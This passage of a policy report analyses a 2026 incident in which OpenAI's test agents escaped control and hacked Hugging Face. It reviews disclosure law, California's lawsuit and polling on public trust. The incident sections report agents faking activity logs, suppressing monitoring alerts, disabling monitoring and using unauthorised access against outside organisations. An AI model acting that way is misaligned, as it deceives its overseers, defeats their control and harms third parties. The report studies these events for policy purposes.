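| 20 July | The agent's link to OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, from its own investigation, by its account |
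| 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility | The public, from OpenAI |
| 28 July | Access to accounts on other services | The public, from OpenAI |
| 26 August | The warning signs since May | The public, from OpenAI |
| 4 September | The posts on the German wiki | The public, from outside researchers |
| Late September | Unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States | The public, from press reports |
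| 30 September | Notices to 100 outside organisations | The public, from OpenAI |
| Early October | Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The public, from OpenAI |
| 16 November | More than 80 losses of control during testing | The public, from California's Attorney General |

### What prompted the disclosures

OpenAI often disclosed an incident only after someone else had found it or was about to. It announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in after the victim had gone public, and it acknowledged the wiki posts the day after outside researchers described them. During an investigation, it told California about the 80 losses of control. European legislators had no better source than the public did, and Brando Benifei complained that he had learned of the break-in from a blog post.

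OpenAI has also disclosed problems that it did not appear forced to reveal. Nobody outside the company seems to have known about the missed warnings in May before OpenAI published them, and it volunteered the October finding about disabled monitoring, even though this embarrassed it further. Its motive is hard to judge from outside, because a company that expects investigators to find something may prefer to publish it first.

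Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's first post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No American law required either company to publish anything, so their disclosures are modest evidence that a norm of admitting such incidents was forming. OpenAI also accepted delays to its own work, pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that others would follow, because only the leading companies are able to slow down.

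A single case can't establish how common these problems are. After July, OpenAI searched its records with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and a company that searches hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A rival that has reported three incidents may be safer than OpenAI or may not have looked. The case also can't show whether a stricter law would have led to earlier disclosure of the wiki incident. But it does show that a serious break-in can happen at a company covered by the law without anyone having to tell the public.

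### The outside review and the dismissals

In July OpenAI invited the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models had behaved. According to their report, published the same day as OpenAI's, about 1,200 agents had found the unauthorised channel, 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs.

OpenAI set narrow limits on the review, however. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the reviewers could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. That period excludes the warning in late May and the response after 19 July. The reviewers could therefore report a lot about the models but very little about the company's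 decisions.

News emerged around 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Duball, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of the researchers confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the review. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the same explanation. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

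Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what information the three shared. OpenAI has a fair point that a company will hesitate to let evaluators in if its staff can give them anything they like. But it had kept parts of the incident outside the review, so an employee who thought the evaluators were missing something important had few approved ways to tell them. Other employees will probably be more careful about what they say to evaluators now, even if OpenAI was within its rights.

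SB 53's whistleblower section might not have helped the three, because it does not protect reports to outside evaluators. They would have had much better protection if they had given the same information to the Attorney General and met the law's conditions.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators at a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed one anyway, though such a report would have been confidential.

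Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the law's four kinds of critical safety incident and also concluded that a report was arguably not due. Three of the four require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, and it has three conditions:

- **The model must have used deception to subvert controls.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which METR and Redwood described in August, make this condition much easier to meet.
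- **It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.** OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and it had not set out to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met.
- **The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from 50 deaths or a billion dollars of destruction.

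The third condition is less settled than Snow suggested. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss of control possible. SB 53 also lists an autonomous cyberattack as a route to catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their reports, and no court has ruled on the question. Still, if the agency that receives SB 53 reports did not think one was due, it is hard to fault OpenAI for agreeing.

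The October finding may come closer to the legal definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If they did this during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply, but whether it increased catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

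A report would have given the state little information. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after its blog post. Arnold and Llerena list details that the short form leaves out, including how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to restart testing. OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, but the public did not learn this until 26 August.

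They also find a flaw in the design of SB 53. Incident reports are meant to give a government the information it needs to judge how dangerous an event was, but the law requires a company to report an event only if the company first decides that it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A company that isn't sure will usually not report the event. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, starting with a short notice and adding detail later, and would let a regulator adjust the reporting categories over time.

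The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That reasoning makes sense for a minor incident such as a stolen laptop, but it is less convincing for a developer that lost control of hundreds of agents.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, in San Francisco.

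The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance statute, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. However, a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaches another law, so the state could in principle still use a violation of SB 53 to help prove its case.

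Bonta may have chosen these laws over SB 53 because of their remedies. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, but under the laws he chose, Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up related profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The civil penalties under these laws are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 of them to equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more to the company than either sum.

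The state's main allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted in its August post that its monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on these tests, which supports part of the state's case. But the state will have to show that OpenAI had earlier promised such monitoring for internal tests, not only for products on sale.

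OpenAI had told the public about only 27 losses of control during testing, the complaint alleges, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. It also allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are still allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent review, the company's stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Other developers have had similar incidents, which is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI is unusually dangerous but does not show whether the company misled people.

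The nuisance claim looks harder to win. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer data sets, which is serious for those customers but falls short of harm to the whole community. The state argues that a future attack could put any service connected to the internet at risk, but a judge may be reluctant to treat that possibility as a present nuisance.

The lawsuit could also affect how open other companies are. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting remains voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Other developers might respond to the lawsuit by looking less closely for incidents or recording less. Bonta could reply that he is suing OpenAI over what it withheld. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of event would reduce the problem, because a company would no longer stand out for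 being open.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as the state's case but cites a wider range of incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote-count data in Georgia. News reports linked both incidents to Anthropic's models. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge seems unlikely to stop five companies' research under a general consumer law, but the suit could force them to hand over documents.

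The press reported at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC could examine largely the same statements as California. According to Mission Local, members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. The European Commission was also questioning OpenAI.

These inquiries are slow, and they are limited by how far back they can look and by what a company chose to record. But they have already produced the figure of more than 80 incidents, which SB 53 did not, and getting it took a subpoena-backed investigation.

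### OpenAI's request for a tougher law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models during training and testing and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had not supported the bill until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

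OpenAI proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. The wiki posts probably would not, because the wiki was public, and neither would attacks on OpenAI's own systems, such as the one in July that gave the agents administrator access to one of its research clusters.

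Critics thought the request was somewhat convenient for OpenAI. It came in the last days of California's legislative session, when there was little time to change the law. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that it let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, nevertheless welcomed the specific proposal. He thought it was useful for OpenAI to tell legislators that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

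State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Nobody can test his claim, and an annual audit could easily have missed what happened between May and July. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

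### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

In September Newsom issued an executive order that asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including ways to shut down dangerous models. He also told state agencies to speed up the implementation of two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

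The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after Bonta filed his lawsuit. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would give the state four new roles:

- setting baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to the companies;
- requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
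- receiving reports on more kinds of incident, and ordering an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- capping "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The new proposals are a large change of direction from SB 53. They are based on the view that telling the public is not enough, and that the state needs its own standards and someone to check compliance. The Hugging Face incident supports the case for checking better than the case for standards. OpenAI's trouble in July came largely from failing to act on what its own staff and tools had detected, and a written standard might not have changed that. A cap on self-improvement addresses a different danger.

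### Evaluators inside companies

On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the August hearing, introduced Assembly Bill 1. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a supporter's close reading of the bill, describes it as SB 53 with evaluators inside companies, a threshold of 10^25 operations and real enforcement. The bill would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, strengthen penalties and provide for emergency shutdowns. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Bonta's department is a sponsor.

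PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also identifies the independent auditors stationed at the companies as the main change. They would be present while a company trains and tests its models, whereas an ordinary auditor comes once a year and reviews documents the company has prepared.

The events of 2026 are a fairly good argument for giving safety evaluators a legal right to be present at AI companies. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised behaviour in May, and a tool raised an alarm in June, but nobody connected the two. An evaluator who saw both, and whose only job was safety, might have done so before the agents reached Hugging Face. Such evaluators would not need an invitation, so a company could not confine them to 18 chosen days. They could also watch models that the company never releases.

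They might also have failed. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the June alert and thought the test could continue, and an outsider who knew less about the systems could have made the same mistake. Someone who works beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Qualified people without ties to the developers would be as hard to find as they are for scorecards. Each additional person with access to unreleased models and security systems also gives attackers another way to steal secrets.

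The dismissals suggest that evaluators need more than access. They learn a great deal from employees, who will say little if they can lose their jobs for it. Under a law like AB 1, staff would need protection for answering an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator would need the right to take serious concerns to the state without the company's permission. Without that right, an evaluator could learn a lot and be unable to tell anyone. If both protections are in place, embedding evaluators seems worth the drawbacks for the handful of companies that train the most capable models.

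Lowering the compute threshold is less relevant to this case. SB 53 already covered OpenAI, and no report resulted because of how the law defines an incident. A threshold of 10^25 training operations would match the EU's rule and cover more efficiently trained models, but hundreds of models may soon exceed it. There would be far too few resident evaluators for all of them, so the full set of duties would have to stay limited to the largest developers.

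Some opponents will call the bill regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. Mowshowitz replies that its serious restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and would leave them worse off. He is probably right, as long as small developers don't have to pay for evaluators. Individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have spoken in favour of the bill, though not on behalf of their employers.

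AB 1 is also the milder of two bills that Bonta's department is sponsoring. The other, SB 27, was introduced on the same day and would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research. It could also cap how fast their models improve. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Legislators who find those two bills too drastic may see AB 1 as a compromise. Mowshowitz expects AB 1's text to need technical corrections before it passes, and the federal bills that would override state AI laws could block it.

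## Surveys and experiments on disclosure and public trust

The companies that signed the September accord wrote that its audits would give the public confidence, and the expert group that advised California expected disclosure to promote trust. Pollsters have since asked thousands of people what they want from AI companies, and a smaller number of researchers have tested how people react when they learn that someone has checked an AI system. The results seem to conflict, because large majorities ask for disclosure and outside testing, but in several experiments a certificate made little difference to how much people trusted the system.

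### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that simply increasing public trust is the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects three common views: that trust has greatly declined, that society should have more of it, and that the task is to rebuild it. In *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) says that sensible people want to place both trust and mistrust where they are deserved. A company is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable. Trust is other people's response to the company, so they may trust a company that doesn't deserve it or mistrust one that does deserve their trust.

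Suppose there are ten AI companies, five careful and five careless, and 40% of the public trusts each of them. The table compares two changes.

| | Trust in each careful company | Trust in each careless company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Companies publish evidence that people can use | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Every company displays the same reassuring label | 60% | 60% | 60% |

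Publishing the evidence lowers average trust but is clearly the better change, because far fewer people rely on the careless companies. The label raises average trust by leading people to trust companies that don't deserve it. By O'Neill's standard, a disclosure succeeds when it lowers trust in an unsafe company.

When OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its staff had missed warning signs, readers had a good reason to trust its monitoring less and some reason to trust its honesty more. A poll that asked only "Do you trust OpenAI?" would not separate the two.

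Most people also can't judge the evidence for themselves and usually have to rely on someone else's judgement, so it matters whom they trust to check it. O'Neill (2009) raises the same difficulty about medicine and biotechnology in *The quest for trustworthiness*, where patients and citizens have to judge experts who know far more than they do.

### How much people trust AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the most direct question, which was how much Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot and 21% said some, while 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). They finished two days before the September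 accord, so the poll can't show whether the accord reassured the public.

Other pollsters ask about a much wider group of companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of them had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% of respondents in a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. These questions cover a bank that uses a chatbot as well as the company that trained it, so the answers are only rough evidence about frontier developers.

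Polls do not show a clear drop in trust after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In February, nearly two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, got 64% when it asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September.

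Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that Americans' ratings of AI had even improved. In early October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Some of that change may be sampling noise, and an opinion of AI isn't the same as an opinion of the companies. Still, it would be wrong to say that the incidents turned the public against AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, but it connects this to views on jobs and business use as well as on AI's overall impact.

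Perhaps the incidents changed so little because many people already expected the worst of the companies, or because they worry more about other things. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many people also don't follow these disputes closely. When a pollster asked in June whether the government or Anthropic should be trusted more to judge if an Anthropic model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

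Attitudes vary widely between countries. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half (46%) were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought regulation was necessary. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of people in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country compared. The average was 54%, and the share was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. The American polls are therefore a poor guide to how a disclosure law might affect trust elsewhere.

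### Support for compulsory testing and disclosure

Most Americans want regulation of the companies rather than a ban or no action. The June poll on the Anthropic model came from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 adults a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Its question was specifically about publishing safety tests, so it is the closest poll to the subject of the transparency laws. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a May poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked a more general question over the summer.

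| Poll, 2026 | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | Requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight, June | Requiring independent review of those systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight, June | Letting the federal government block a system that poses a risk | 80% support |
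| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| The Hill, May, Republican voters only | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or no testing before release | 71%, 17% and 12% |
| Rutgers, July–August | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

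The Verasight questions probably overstate how firmly people hold these views, because they mention no drawback. Almost anyone will agree that a company should publish safety results if the question omits that publication might help an attacker or a competitor. The Quinnipiac question mentions a drawback, slower development, and support is almost the same. But 69% of the same respondents thought it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that the results don't show which goal they would put first. The Rutgers question, which sets safety against innovation, gets a smaller majority, but it also asks about regulation in general, which is a much bigger step than a test or a report.

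Only 17% of Republican voters chose voluntary testing, four months before a Republican president signed a voluntary accord with six companies. A campaign group paid for that poll, so the exact figures need some caution. Verasight's respondents were also suspicious of the industry's own proposals for regulation. Only 9% thought these proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and a third did not know enough to say. Companies therefore seem unlikely to get credit for safety promises they write themselves.

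Pollsters also use "transparency" to mean both companies disclosing how they use AI and developers disclosing their safety tests. In March 2026, 76% of Quinnipiac's respondents said companies weren't transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In the Rutgers survey, 76% also favoured companies disclosing when AI makes decisions about customers. Neither result shows support for SB 53 or the EU's Code, because a summary of biological weapons tests wouldn't tell loan applicants whether a computer had rejected them.

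### Companies or governments as overseers

Poll results appear to conflict on whether people trust companies or the government more. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence in companies. Yet when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% chose the companies.

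The two results are compatible, because a person can expect the government to regulate badly and still prefer government regulation to letting a company judge its own product. Another 35% of Verasight's respondents were unsure, so neither side has a settled majority.

Confidence in a government regulator also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A regulator that reassures one party's supporters may worry the other's, and an election could reverse their positions.

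This may explain why people favour independent experts. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies or direct testing by government. Gallup also found majorities for independent expert testing and for government regulation in a 2025 study with SCSP, a think tank concerned with technological competition. In the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), Americans wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops, and put AI companies fourth. The institute is not neutral on this question, but its ranking is consistent with the other polls.

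### Experiments with certificates and labels

Polls show what people say they want. Researchers have to show a disclosure to some people and withhold it from others to measure how it changes trust. Nearly all of the relevant experiments use certificates or labels, which condense the result of an outside check into a form that customers can read in seconds.

Some of these experiments found that labels increase trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate made the system seem even more trustworthy. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others chosen to match the census. Labels raised trust, especially when the stakes were high. They eased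 worries about privacy and data protection in particular.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest it. One group learned nothing about the quality of their automated adviser. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. A fourth group had a human adviser. The differences in trust between the groups were close to zero. Learning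 afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed people's trust substantially.

If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people. A study with groups that small can usually detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but it could easily miss a difference half that large. It is therefore good evidence that the certificate had no big effect on trust, but only weak evidence against a small effect, which could still matter to a company with millions of customers.

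The results may differ for several reasons. Some labels come from an agency people don't know, so the seal gives them little to go on. There may also be what Tausch and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call a "trust tipping point", where a label raises trust only until people think a system is good enough. If so, labels might raise trust more in frontier developers, whose leaders most Americans distrust, than in a familiar banking app. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it on those companies.

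OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. At first, a certificate made them trust the system more and watch it less carefully. After they had used it, these effects faded and the system's reliability mattered more.

That is reassuring for ordinary faults, because customers soon notice if a certified chatbot gives bad answers, but much less so for catastrophic risks. Millions of people could use a model every day for years without learning anything about whether its safeguards would stop someone building a biological weapon. Their experience can't reveal that a certificate is misleading, so the extra trust and reduced vigilance might last until something went badly wrong.

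Words alone can have a similar effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios, but it did make them more inclined to see the technology as benevolent and easy to use. They had no more evidence about the cars' safety than before, so this is the kind of trust O'Neill warns against. A frontier developer could get the same benefit by describing its models as trustworthy, without doing any more testing.

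*Beyond Black Boxes* also found that people who saw labelled systems came to trust unlabelled ones less. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, companies disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news, and some people in this study seem to have done so unprompted. A developer that refused an audit after its rivals had accepted one might therefore lose trust. This pressure can still leave many firms silent, as it did with restaurants in Maricopa County.

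### When honesty costs trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested a different kind of disclosure: people admitting that they used AI in their work. In 13 experiments, those who admitted it were trusted less than those who said nothing. Students' trust in a professor, for example, fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust fell because using AI made the work seem less legitimate.

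These results don't apply directly to a frontier developer. People already know that OpenAI works with AI, and its safety reports concern whether a model is dangerous, while the professor's admission concerns whether a person did their own job. The experiments therefore don't prove that safety reports reduce trust.

Three of their findings may still apply to AI companies, though. First, people who disclose that they used AI can be trusted less than people who say nothing, which is a problem for any system that relies on companies to volunteer bad news. Second, the loss of trust was about the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law therefore won't spare a company that loss, but it can make the company's rivals disclose too. Third, trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when people admitted it themselves. If that holds for accidents, OpenAI would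 have done better to disclose its agents' posts on the German wiki before outside researchers found them.

### How a disclosure might reach the public

Disclosure is least likely to affect public trust through people reading what the companies publish, for the reasons Ben-Shahar and Schneider give about disclosures of every kind. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) expected that technical measures on an AI label might overwhelm or bore ordinary users. A frontier system card can run to hundreds of pages. No experiment seems to have given members of the public a real system card and measured their trust before and after.

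Journalists and experts could instead read the documents and give the public their verdict. The label experiments test a short version of this, since a label gives an expert's verdict without the reasoning. They suggest that it works if people trust the expert. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* also wanted a centralised system, so that companies couldn't make up their own labels. The September accord is less centralised than that, because it lets each company choose its auditor. A newspaper article about a damning audit would probably change more minds than a seal does, because bad news tends to be more memorable, but the label studies didn't test this.

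*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the fullest case for this second route. It points to finance, healthcare and food safety, where certificates turn complicated assessments into signals that buyers, regulators and investors can act on. It proposes independent certificates for AI based on outcomes, but it argues from these other industries and does not test the idea. Under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, outside certification produced no measurable fall in companies' pollution or accidents. A certificate for AI would therefore have to be based on how models behave, as the proposal intends, and not only on whether a company has the right procedures.

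People might also trust a company's statements because they know someone can punish it for lying. In her talk, O'Neill describes a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. Grossman's warranty works similarly. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a penalty large enough to hurt and a regulator able to discover the lie. On this view, the public needn't read the company's documents, because the threat of punishment deters the company from lying in them.

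The idea that penalties for false safety claims would increase trust is attractive but has the least direct evidence of all. No experiment appears to have told people about different penalties and compared their trust in the company. The comparison between Singapore and the United States doesn't test this either, since people in Singapore may trust their government for reasons unrelated to AI. In the United States, where 67% doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, a fine of up to $1 million may not reassure many people even if they have heard of it.

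The last route is to admit failures promptly. A company that reports its own accident shows that it looks for problems and doesn't hide them. Schilke and Reimann's result on exposure supports this a little. The events of 2026 are a poor test, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. In a better test, researchers would describe the same accident to all participants and vary only who revealed it and how soon.

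### Why people ask for checks that don't reassure them

Polls measure support for disclosure, while experiments measure its effect on trust, which partly explains why their results conflict. Someone may want companies to publish safety tests in order to expose the companies' failings, or to let experts do so, without expecting to feel reassured. That person would support disclosure in Verasight's poll and show no increase in trust in an experiment, without contradiction.

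People seem to misjudge what will influence them. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said certification was very important when choosing one. In their own experiment, the certificate hardly mattered. In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, people most wanted a seal based on formal verification, which was also the kind they understood least. They may have wanted it because it sounded thorough. A poll in which 89% of people want independent review is good evidence that a law requiring it would be popular, but provides little evidence about whether the law would make them trust the companies more.

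The experiments could have missed a real effect because their participants mostly read a short description of an imaginary product from a company they had never heard of. People form opinions of real companies over years, from news stories, scandals and the views of people they know. Ten years of clean audits might therefore raise trust a lot even if a single certificate has no effect. Aviation probably earned its reputation through this kind of long record, which no online study could reproduce.

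When polls and experiments conflict on trust, the experiments deserve more weight because they compare people who received the information with people who didn't. Polls are better evidence of what the public wants from the law. Legislators can reasonably require disclosure because voters want it and experts can use it, but they should be wary of promising that it will restore trust. Companies also shouldn't treat an unchanged trust score as proof that their safety reports are useless.

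### The missing experiments

No published experiment appears to test a frontier developer's safety disclosures directly. The closest experiments concern investment advisers, cars and medical or laboratory tools, and they mostly test whether trust rises. For the reasons O'Neill gives, a better question is whether trust in careful companies rises relative to trust in careless ones.

A useful study could take two real transparency reports, one with strong test results and outside review, the other with weak results and no outside review. Each participant would see one report, either in full, as a journalist's summary or as an auditor's grade. If people trusted the company with the stronger report more only when they saw the summary or the grade, that would support relying on experts to read the reports for the public. If both reports raised trust in every format, the disclosures would be working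 as advertising. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that a regulator can check the claims and fine the company, to test whether enforcement affects trust.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) have already built much of what such a study needs. They simulated a market in which some AI systems were of low quality, and varied both how common these were and how much the rules made sellers disclose. They compared people's choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer, so their design measures whether people rely on the right systems, not just whether they feel confident. Adapting it to catastrophic risk would be harder, because participants can't experience a one-in-a-thousand disaster in a half-hour session.
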